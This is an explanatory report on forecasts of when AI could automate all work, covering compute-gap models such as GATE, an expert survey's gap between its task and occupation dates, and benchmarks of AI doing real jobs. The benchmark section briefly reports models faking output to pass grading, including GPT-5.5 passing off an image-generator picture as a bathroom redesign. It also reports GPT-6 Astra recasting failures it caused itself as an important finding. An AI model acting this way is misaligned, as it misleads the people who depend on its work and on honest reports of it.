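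The time to cross the gap is its size divided by the growth rate of effective compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that physical training compute grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and software efficiency by about 0.4. At the combined rate of 0.9, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 4.4 years to cross, and each extra order of magnitude adds 1.1 years. Davidson's model predicts a faster crossing because AI takes over part of AI research and investment rises. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his forecast for the time from 20% to 100% automation as about three years, and *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives it as four.

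Both accounts describe the endpoint as automating everything people do for work, but Davidson's gap covers only cognitive tasks, so it leaves out physical work such as roofing.

The figure of 10,000 for the gap is a judgement, because no one has trained a system that can do all cognitive tasks, so the upper end of the gap can't be measured. The gap could be wide because the economy contains a huge variety of tasks and AI suits some much better than others, but it could be narrow if most of the hard tasks need the same few abilities, such as learning on the job.

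*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, disputes the speed of the crossing instead. It argues that AI companies lack computing power for experiments more than they lack researchers. Running a digital researcher uses some of that computing power, so one only as good as the best people might not be worth running. On this view, automated research speeds up progress only once the AI's ideas are better than people's. If that removed the whole acceleration, the crossing would take about 4.4 years at the earlier trend instead of three, a much smaller change than widening the gap by two or three orders of magnitude would make. The delay would be longer if growth in spending on compute also slowed.

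### From compute to tasks in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, applies the same idea to all economically useful tasks in the world economy. Investment buys computing power and research, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment.

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives an explicit formula for the share of tasks that AI can do. Let $C$ be effective training compute, $T$ the amount needed for every task, and $\Delta$ the gap in orders of magnitude. The share stays at a starting value of 10% until $C$ reaches $T/10^{\Delta}$. It then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

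$$f(C) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} T - \Delta)}{\Delta},$$

until it reaches 100% at $C = T$. By default $T$ is $10^{36.5}$ operations. The gap is 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between $T$ and the largest training run at the start of 2025, which the paper puts at $5 \times 10^{25}$. This works out as follows:

1. The distance is 36.5 − 25.7 = 10.8 orders of magnitude.
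2. The gap is 55% of this, or 5.9 orders of magnitude.
3. Automation therefore starts to rise above 10% at about $10^{30.6}$ operations.
4. Each order of magnitude after that adds about 15 percentage points.

Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it is used. At the default settings, this counts as multiplying training compute by about 316, so a training run of $10^{34}$ effective operations is enough for full automation.

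On a straight line, going from 90% to 100% of tasks automated takes 4.6 times as much compute, and going from 99% to 100% takes only 16% more. If compute grows by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, the last tenth of tasks would be automated in about nine months. *GATE* therefore has almost no long tail, and this follows from the chosen formula rather than from any measurement of hard tasks.

Today's evidence would fit equally well with a different curve above 90%, in which each further order of magnitude of compute only halves the remaining share. Getting from 10% down to one part in 800 would then take 6.3 orders of magnitude, or seven years at the same speed. If compute grew by only 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it would take about 16 years. According to the paper, the framework can accommodate any curve of this kind, so a user who expects a long tail could include one.

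### The evidence behind GATE's numbers

*GATE* takes its compute requirement from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" method of 2020, which estimates the training compute AI would need by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. It gives a range from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$, a factor of 100 million. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model used the same method and that Cotra's report gave a median date of 2050. *GATE* and Davidson's model therefore don't provide independent estimates of how hard full automation is.

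Epoch AI says it has "only weak evidence" about the size of the gap. Its default value for this parameter is based partly on earlier forecasts, including Davidson's, that AI could automate many tasks within a decade, and partly on the 2023 language-model exposure scores. Physical compute grows by about five orders of magnitude in a decade, which places the start of widespread automation near $10^{30.5}$ operations.

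The table below shows how the end date changes with the compute requirement. It assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate, whereas in *GATE* investment responds to expected rewards. It counts time from the start of 2025 and includes the gain from letting models compute for longer when they are used.

| Effective compute for full automation | Years at 0.9 orders of magnitude a year | Years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year |
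|---|---|---|
| $10^{33}$ | 5 | 12 |
| $10^{36.5}$ (default) | 9 | 21 |
| $10^{41}$ | 14 | 32 |

The paper's ranges, which also cover physical limits on computing and on software efficiency, allow much longer delays. With the most pessimistic value for each limit and a requirement of $10^{41}$, training the necessary system would take all of the world's computers more than 70 years at their maximum capacity. With the default limits, it would take well under a year once the world's computers had reached their maximum capacity.

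In the formula, $T$ fixes the compute needed for full automation, so a wider gap only makes automation begin earlier. With a gap of 80% of the distance, the top of Epoch AI's range, automation would already have begun to rise by the start of 2025. But someone who is confident about when AI will reach 20% of tasks, and measures the gap forward from there, would conclude that a wider gap delays full automation.

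At 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, the default settings keep automation at 10% until about the middle of 2027. That fits poorly with the estimate by Yee and colleagues that 2024 technology could already automate 57% of US work hours, although the 10% was chosen partly to make the model match spending on computers. A forecaster could fix the mismatch by lowering the total requirement or by widening the gap, but only the first change brings full automation forward. Early automation by itself supports both changes equally.

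### GATE's results and later revisions

When it launched the model in March 2025, Epoch AI reported that even under conservative assumptions the world could, within two decades, assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks. In the model, going from just over half of tasks to all of them requires 3.2 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, which would take less than four years at recent rates of growth.

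*GATE* assumes that every task becomes automatable with enough compute and that software can replace people without extra equipment such as robots. It ranks tasks only by complexity and has no category for physical work. It also leaves out the cost of collecting data, which could be high for tasks learned through physical practice. These omissions affect much of the work that other studies find hardest to automate, so they probably make the model's end date too early.

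Moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond about $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ physical operations, according to work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that the paper cites. The default requirement falls inside that range, at about $10^{30}$ physical operations after the maximum gains from longer computation when the model is used and from better software. It would be far above the range if software improved less than expected.

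Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, examined the model's results three months after its release. By default, it calls for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 and predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They then added three sources of delay: companies that capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot change tasks. These slowed growth, but it still became explosive around full automation. Since investment pays for compute, the unrealistic early spending probably makes the default dates too early. Some AI researchers instead consider the model too conservative, because AI in the model cannot rapidly improve its own software without growth in the wider economy.

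Epoch AI has not since settled how long the last occupations will take to automate. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* still listed calibration with real-world data as further work. In late November 2026, the model's documentation gave the same defaults of $10^{36.5}$ operations and 55%. It listed both among the parameters that matter most and said that a full sensitivity analysis was still planned. The range for eventual software efficiency had widened, reaching $10^{12}$ times the 2025 level, compared with $10^{8}$ in the paper.

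Users can also cap the share of tasks that AI will ever be able to do. A cap of 80% rules out full automation, but Epoch AI finds that if the cap is high enough, the model generally behaves much the same until automation reaches it. Jones and Tonetti's simulations gave a similar result.

The documentation gives the example of investors who see a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and a 20% chance that there is no limit. Once AI passes 50%, they can rule out the first possibility. Without other information, they should keep the odds between the other two at three to two, which makes full automation 40% likely. (The documentation divides the discarded 50% equally between these two and gets 45%, which does not follow the updating rule in the technical paper.) The investors' confidence in full automation has doubled because AI passed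 one possible limit, but they have learned nothing about whether it will stop at 80%.

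## What AI researchers say about the last occupations

Models of full automation depend heavily on how hard the hardest work is, which nobody can measure yet. Another approach is to ask AI researchers for their judgement. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) does this on a large scale. In one part, respondents have to think of an occupation that will be among the last to become automatable. That part produces much later dates than the part about tasks, and the reasons for the difference affect how much weight either date deserves.

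### Who answered

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For the 2023 round, it looked up everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and reached 18,459 working email addresses. In a pilot, it offered payment to about 1,000 researchers and none to another 1,000, compared the response rates, and then offered everyone $50. About 15% took part.

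People who answer a survey may think differently from those who ignore it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, although researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Enthusiasts for AI forecasting don't seem to have dominated the sample, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Most respondents were therefore judging a subject they had not studied closely.

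The 2022 round covered only two of the six venues. In 2023, respondents from those two gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the changes between the two rounds.

### How the answers become a date

AI Impacts assigned respondents at random to a question about all tasks (HLMI) or one about all occupations (FAOL). In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first and 774 the second. Each question also came in two forms:

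- Fixed years: how likely is the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years (for HLMI), or within 10, 20 and 50 years (for FAOL)?
- Fixed probabilities: in how many years will the milestone have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened?

The form of the question makes a large difference to researchers' forecasts. Their answers imply a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years when the question takes the fixed-years form, but within 17 years when it takes the other form.

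Either form yields three points per person, each a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. This is a curve with two adjustable parameters, which gives a probability $F_i(t)$ that respondent $i$ expects the milestone by year $t$. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

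Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw data. The median respondent gave FAOL a 50% chance of happening within 70 years, while the mean answer for reaching 50% was about 784,000 years.

### The run-up to the last occupation

The FAOL respondents first gave forecasts for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and forecast when that would happen. Finally, they forecast FAOL itself, which covers all occupations.

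Truck drivers and retail salespersons had the earliest forecast dates for automation, around the early or mid 2030s. Surgeons and AI researchers came later, and full automation of labour (FAOL) came last. According to AI Impacts, the dates for all four occupations were earlier in 2023 than in 2022, and the date for AI researchers was about 25 years earlier. The 2023 dates for the other three occupations were still later than their 2016 dates.

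Respondents disagreed widely even about the occupations that are easier to automate. When asked how likely it was that retail sales would be fully automatable by 2043, the middle half of them gave answers from 30% to 90%. The main text of the paper by Grace and colleagues does not list the occupations that respondents chose as the last to become fully automatable.

### Three rounds of results

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap in years |
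|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In 2023, AI researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2037, so the two forecasts were only ten years apart at that probability.

The FAOL date is much less stable than the HLMI date. It moved 28 years later between the first two rounds, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the second change, because Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among respondents who named years. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median times to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL also fell, from 50, 100 and 200 years in the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), to 40, 70 and 100 years in 2023.

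AI Impacts has since released the 2024 results. Their title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates moved earlier again. The 2023 round is still good for examining the gap between the two questions, because the anonymised individual answers are public and Adamczewski has reanalysed them.

### Why the gap is puzzling

Because occupations are made up of tasks, HLMI should come no earlier than FAOL. It could come later, since people also perform tasks that aren't part of any occupation. Yet respondents expected HLMI 69 years before FAOL.

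This must come from how the two groups understood the questions or how the researchers processed the answers. Participants were assigned at random, with hundreds in each group, so the groups' views should be much the same on average.

Another of the survey's results conflicts with a gap this long. AI Impacts told some respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and asked how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of it. The median of the 282 answers was 60%. If HLMI arrived in 2047, such machines would then more likely than not exist by 2077, almost 40 years before the FAOL date. The comparison is not exact, because "vastly better" here meant vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, whereas FAOL requires machines to be both better and cheaper. Even so, these respondents were asked about whole professions and expected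 a much shorter delay.

### Extrapolation

Respondents to the fixed-years form gave no probability for FAOL beyond 50 years, which for the 2023 round means 2073, so all later estimates come from the fitted curves. The median answers were 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years. A gamma curve through the last two points reaches 50% around 2180, more than a century after the last year respondents considered. A Weibull curve, another standard choice, reaches 50% around 2165 from the same two points.

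Adamczewski tried several kinds of curve and found that the choice made little difference once all responses were combined. But any such curve eventually approaches 100%, so it treats respondents who think full automation may never be possible as expecting it very late.

Extrapolation makes the exact year 2116 unreliable, but it cannot be the source of the gap, which is already present at the dates that both groups considered:

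| Years after the 2023 survey | HLMI, median | FAOL, median | HLMI, mean | FAOL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 18% | 6% |
| 20 | 30% | 2% | 35% | 12% |

Among respondents who named the years themselves, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 70 years for full automation of labour (FAOL). These figures required no extrapolation.

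### The no-disruption clause

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents asked about FAOL could allow for a war or a collapse of research funding, which would lower their probabilities.

The table shows how much disruption they would have to expect. If both groups hold the same views about technology, and a major disruption would prevent FAOL for the whole period, the chance of such a disruption would have to be about two thirds to lower the ten-year mean from 18% to 6%. The required chance is nearly the same at 20 years. It is hard to believe that AI researchers thought a disruption that serious was this likely by 2033. The clause was also missing from the questions about truck drivers and retail salespersons, yet respondents gave those occupations fairly early dates. The missing clause probably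 explains a small part of the gap at most.

### What counts as a task

Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something short and well specified. The 39 tasks listed elsewhere in the survey would encourage this reading, since they include transcribing speech, playing Angry Birds and writing simple Python code. An occupation also involves responsibilities that nobody can specify so neatly. If "every task" excluded these, HLMI would be much easier to reach than FAOL.

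This reading is plausible, and researchers who score occupations from official task lists face the same problem. But it doesn't easily explain the answers about machines vastly better than humans at all professions. Those respondents also had to reason from HLMI to whole professions, and their median answer was a 60% chance that such machines would exist within 30 years of HLMI.

There is only limited evidence for a related suggestion, that respondents thought of tasks as mental work and of occupations as partly physical. The gap would then be the time robotics needs to catch up. Several of the 39 tasks are physical, including folding laundry, assembling Lego from instructions and installing the wiring in a house. Respondents also expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and retail salespersons, who do a good deal of physical work, sooner than AI researchers, who do very little.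 Surgeons, who need great dexterity, fit the suggestion better. None of these four occupations involves physical work in a different place every week, as roofing does, so respondents may still have had such trades in mind when they chose a last occupation.

### The effect of looking for the hardest job

Before reaching the main question, FAOL respondents had considered five occupations, the last of which they chose because it seemed especially hard to automate. HLMI respondents were not first asked to look for a hard case. Someone who tries to imagine "every task" at once may well think of typical tasks, and respondents as a group gave all but six of the survey's 39 example tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

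If this explains the gap, the HLMI date is too early for the question as worded. Full automation requires automating the hardest work, which only the FAOL group had to think about. A respondent who has just given one occupation even odds of being automated by 2120 would contradict themselves by giving all occupations even odds by 2047.

The questions leading up to FAOL could also have pushed the FAOL dates too late. People looking for the hardest job to automate may think of a priest or a judge, roles that stay human largely for reasons the instructions told them to ignore. They may then have chosen a very late date for that occupation and reused it for FAOL.

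This explanation fits the results better than the others. The question about machines vastly better at all professions did not first ask people to identify the hardest one to automate, and it produced a much shorter delay. The evidence is still indirect, but a future survey could test the explanation by leaving out the question about the last occupation for a random half of the FAOL group, or by asking some people for both dates.

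### Feasibility or adoption

The phrase "full automation of labour" suggests an economy in which machines do all the work. Both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, but some may have missed or forgotten that instruction.

Even experts on forecasting have made this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Hurried respondents could have misread the definition too.

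Slow adoption could explain the whole gap only if respondents expected people to keep doing some jobs for about 70 years after machines became better and cheaper at them. Laws and customers' preferences might preserve a few occupations that long. But respondents gave retail salespersons a date only about a decade away, under the same definition and instruction, even though stores could easily take decades to replace all of their staff. Most respondents therefore do not seem to have added a long period of adoption for that occupation, though they may have done so for the one they considered last.

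### Two camps and one average

Respondents disagree about FAOL more sharply than the average suggests. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities from each respondent's curve for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI answers also varied widely, but they did not form two such clusters.

When respondents fall into two camps, their average forecast can be very sensitive to the size of each camp. If 49 of 100 respondents are practically certain that FAOL will be feasible by 2080, and the other 51 are practically certain that it will not be feasible before 2200, the average probability stays at 49% from 2080 to 2200 and reaches 50% only after that. If two people move from the second camp to the first, the average is 51% in 2080, and the headline date is about 120 years earlier. Real opinions are less extreme, but a split of this kind probably helps to explain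 why the FAOL date has changed so much. It also means that few respondents may think the probability reaches 50% around 2116.

### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combining the answers. Since more people answered about HLMI, the reanalysis resamples the FAOL answers so that both questions count equally. It also replaces the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of each respondent's points, and takes the median probability in each year instead of the mean.

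| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For the FAOL date, the reanalysis shows 2110 where the published paper has 2116.)

If the two questions have the same correct answer, it makes sense to pool the responses, because neither group has a better claim to be right and a single forecast makes it harder for writers to pick the date they prefer. Adamczewski also recommends quoting two points of the forecast, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, so that readers don't mistake an uncertain estimate for a precise date.

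The pooled forecast looks much more settled than the answers behind it. Its 80% date is earlier than that of either question alone because it uses the median instead of the mean. Pooling by itself could not produce this result. If three of five respondents are certain of FAOL by some year and two think it impossible, the mean is 60% but the median is 100%. Once a majority is nearly certain, the median stays near 100% however strongly the others disagree. Under the original method, FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843, because a sizeable minority of respondents expect it to take centuries or longer.

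Adamczewski expresses very low confidence that the median is an improvement and only moderate confidence in pooling. The recommended summary also includes the range of opinion, with the middle half of respondents giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

Pooling also assumes that the gap is due only to wording. If the FAOL group gave later dates because they thought about the hardest occupations, their answers contain information that the HLMI answers lack. The pooled 50% date of 2073 would then combine an estimate for typical work with one for the last occupation. A forecaster interested in full automation should look at the FAOL answers separately, even though they are less stable than the HLMI answers.

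### Quoting half of the result

Writers who give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, taken from the first two pages of a Google Scholar search. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

VentureBeat based its headline on a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks in about 20 years, although the article also covers the question about occupations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives 2061 as the median answer to when AI will "exceed human performance". That is the 2016 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the 2023 survey had already replaced with 2047. Readers interested in whole occupations would also need the date for full automation of labour, 2116.

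The researchers who answered a question about every job gave a date 69 years later than the HLMI date of about 2047. Quoting only HLMI could therefore lead readers to think that AI researchers expect machines to be capable of every job by then. Quoting only FAOL would be just as misleading, because it would hide the larger group of respondents whose answers imply that machines could reach that point within a few decades.

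Sarma and colleagues' misreading of FAOL as deployment has a different effect, because it makes the forecasts falsely reassuring. They report both dates and warn that estimates depend heavily on definitions. But if FAOL meant deployment, the two dates would imply that capable machines will arrive around 2047 and that society will then have about 70 years to adjust while employers slowly adopt them. A government could then reasonably put off decisions about retraining or income support. Both questions were in fact about feasibility, so the survey contains no evidence of a 70-year adjustment period.

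### Other people who work on AI

ESPAI samples people who publish at academic venues, so it misses staff at AI companies who no longer publish. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Most expected AI agents to become better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and to change gradually from assistants into autonomous developers. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that explosive growth would follow, which suggests that the gap in ESPAI's sample matters.

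If AI systems took over AI research and progress then sped up sharply, the remaining jobs might be automated soon afterwards. In ESPAI, the forecast date for automating AI researchers is well before the date for FAOL, so respondents as a group seem to expect many occupations to be automated later than their own. Yet the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within 30 years of HLMI. Progress at that speed would make a 69-year delay between HLMI and FAOL unlikely.

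*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which presents a survey by Anthropic, reports that more than half of the company's employees think AI will be capable of at least four fifths of their present work by 2030. That would leave up to a fifth for people to do. Only 5% of US workers expect the same of their own jobs. Part of this difference may be due to the jobs themselves, since each person was judging their own. But the difference was also large when everyone answered the same question about scientific discovery: 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

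Recent experience suggests that AI experts' forecasts have been too cautious, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to think that many of ESPAI's dates for the next ten years are too late, but a weaker reason to move the FAOL date earlier, because a forecaster can underestimate how fast AI improves at most work and still be right that a few occupations will take far longer.

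## Measuring how much work AI can already do

Researchers have also measured directly how much work AI can do. Some give AI systems real or realistic jobs and compare the results with a professional's. Others count the tasks people already use AI for. Almost all of this evidence comes from work done on a computer.

| Measure | Sample | Standard | Result | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remote Labor Index* | 240 freelance projects | At least as good as the freelancer's own work | 41.3% of projects (November 2026) | Physical work, client contact, teamwork |
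| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | At least as good as a professional's work | 74% of tasks (February 2026) | Physical work, unclear instructions, projects lasting weeks |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Tasks from one research group (11 in October 2026) | Everything expected of an employee | No task passed, best average score 82% (November 2026) | Physical work, other kinds of employer |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Conversations with Claude | People use AI for the task | 4% of occupations use AI for at least 75% of their tasks (2025) | Quality of the result, work away from a computer |
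| Open Source Economic Index | 789,768 conversations with ChatGPT | People use AI for the task | 0.4% of occupations use AI for at least 75% of their tasks (2026) | Quality of the result, work away from a computer |

### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* from projects that freelancers had already finished, such as product animations, floor plans and data visualisations. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours. The median price was $200.

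An AI agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files, then works alone. Three people vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as meeting the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly all of them. The team also re-examined all the AI work that had passed, which is a better safeguard.

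In thirteen months the best score rose from six projects to about 99:

| Date | Best model tested | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the July figure at 16.1%, which differs by less than one project. The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also reports about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

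Better models probably explain most of the rise, but the test conditions also improved. Agents originally had one hour per project. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even with a much longer time limit and more software, so those two changes alone did little. The developers found that the critic helped but do not report by how much.

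The automation rate also doesn't account for cost, although FAOL requires machines to be cheaper than people. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, not far below the median freelancer's price. The developers have another measure, "autoflation", which includes cost. Suppose one project costs $200 and another $1,000, and AI can do only the cheaper one, for $50. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls by only 12.5%, from $1,200 to $1,050. In the first round, the projects that Manus completed made up 1.2% of the value of all the projects, about half of its automation rate.

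The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a human needed to complete them increased. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the longest freelance projects will be automated last.

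Grading this work is also hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, which had passed 3.3% of the time. The judge then gave pass rates of 17.9% to GPT-5.5 and 18.8% to Opus 4.8, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and had no textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, which AI judges cannot yet do reliably. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing them than for measuring how much work they can do.

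### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations that involve substantial digital work, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. The tasks include preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment and compiling an investigator's report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

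Professionals then compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February 2026, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). If "better" in the definition of HLMI were taken literally, only the wins would count. That is too strict for some tasks, because an AI cannot beat a human answer that is already as good as possible.

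Another version, GDPval-AA, has since tracked newer models. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs it, gave Claude Fable 5 the top score of 1932 in June 2026. GDPval-AA is good evidence that models have kept improving, but it doesn't show how often they now match professionals, because its AI judge compares models with each other, not with human work.

GDPval gives the AI all the information it needs, apart from facts it can look up on the web, and nobody changes the request halfway through. About 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed, such as one asking for an outlook for the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a newer model can look up what happened.

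Results on the APEX-Agents benchmark suggest that AI could do much worse in messier settings. The benchmark's tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and the AI has to find the relevant documents among duplicates and files from unrelated projects. The tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the best AI score in February 2026 was 30%. The score was also low partly because the developers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

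### One research group's own jobs

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that Epoch's own staff need done, according to an Epoch newsletter. The agents had to rebuild the web interface of the GATE model, write an article from survey data, and copy a finished article onto two websites. The interface worked but gave wrong predictions. Even after about forty comments, the survey article had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it. The best agent invented footnotes when copying the finished article, which had looked like the easiest task.

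Epoch AI later expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had their own workspace and Google account, and got about as much context as a new employee would. They had one attempt per task, without human help.

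In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of these on average, but staff would have had to reject or revise the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

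In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. The two leading models are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so the index did not predict the gap between them on this work.

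A model can have a high average score without passing a single task. If each task has ten requirements and a model always meets eight, it averages 80% but passes none. A model that meets all ten requirements on four tasks out of five, and none on the fifth, has the same average but passes 80% of them. The second model would save an employer far more work, because nobody would have to repair its output on the four tasks it passed.

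The zero pass rate is partly due to how Epoch AI chose the tasks. The team removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, its pass rate can stay at zero while the amount of automated work grows. The sample is also small and comes from one organisation. The results are strong evidence that these models could not replace Epoch AI's researchers in late 2026, but much weaker evidence about office work in general.

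### What people use AI for

Usage data cover many more occupations than these tests do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET. Outsiders can't check the private conversations behind it, so Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, repeated the exercise with a public collection of 3.2 million conversations between ChatGPT and people who had received free access. They did this in three steps:

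1. They kept only unique conversations in English, about 1.7 million.
2. A language model picked out those related to work, which left 789,768.
3. Software found the three O*NET tasks most similar to each request, and another language model rejected the poor matches. About 668,000 conversations matched at least one task.

In Anthropic's index, 4% of occupations use AI for at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with 0.4% in the open index by Somerstep and colleagues. Both figures depend on how many conversations a task needs before it counts, and Somerstep and colleagues had to change that threshold because they had fewer conversations. People who use a free chatbot may also have different jobs from people who use Claude.

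Usage can overstate what AI is able to do. For example, a request for help with a contract still counts as usage if the lawyer throws away the answer. According to polling in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

Usage can also understate how much work AI can do, because employers may forbid AI or workers may not have tried it. The public conversations include models as old as GPT-3.5, so many of them reveal little about what AI could do in 2026. Somerstep and colleagues also tested a newer model, Kimi-k2.5, on almost 5,000 simulated workplace requests in nine occupations. They concluded that AI could complete a larger share of the work than people were using it for. However, the model used software correctly in only about 60% of the cases that required it, and it also wrote the requests and simulated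 the software, so the test is weak evidence about real workplaces.

Anthropic's measure of "observed exposure" is meant to track automation more closely. It combines usage data with ratings of what language models could do in theory, and gives more weight to uses in which AI does the work by itself than to uses in which it assists a person. A high score suggests that people in an occupation are already handing tasks over to AI. A low score is harder to interpret, because it could mean that AI cannot do the work or that people have not adopted AI for it.

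### Three meanings of "percent automated"

A technical writer might work 40 hours a week on ten tasks. One task is to write ten short product manuals a week, which take an hour each. AI can draft eight of these manuals well enough to publish, so its success rate is 80%. The writer also uses AI for parts of five other tasks, so usage data would show AI in six of the ten tasks, or 60%.

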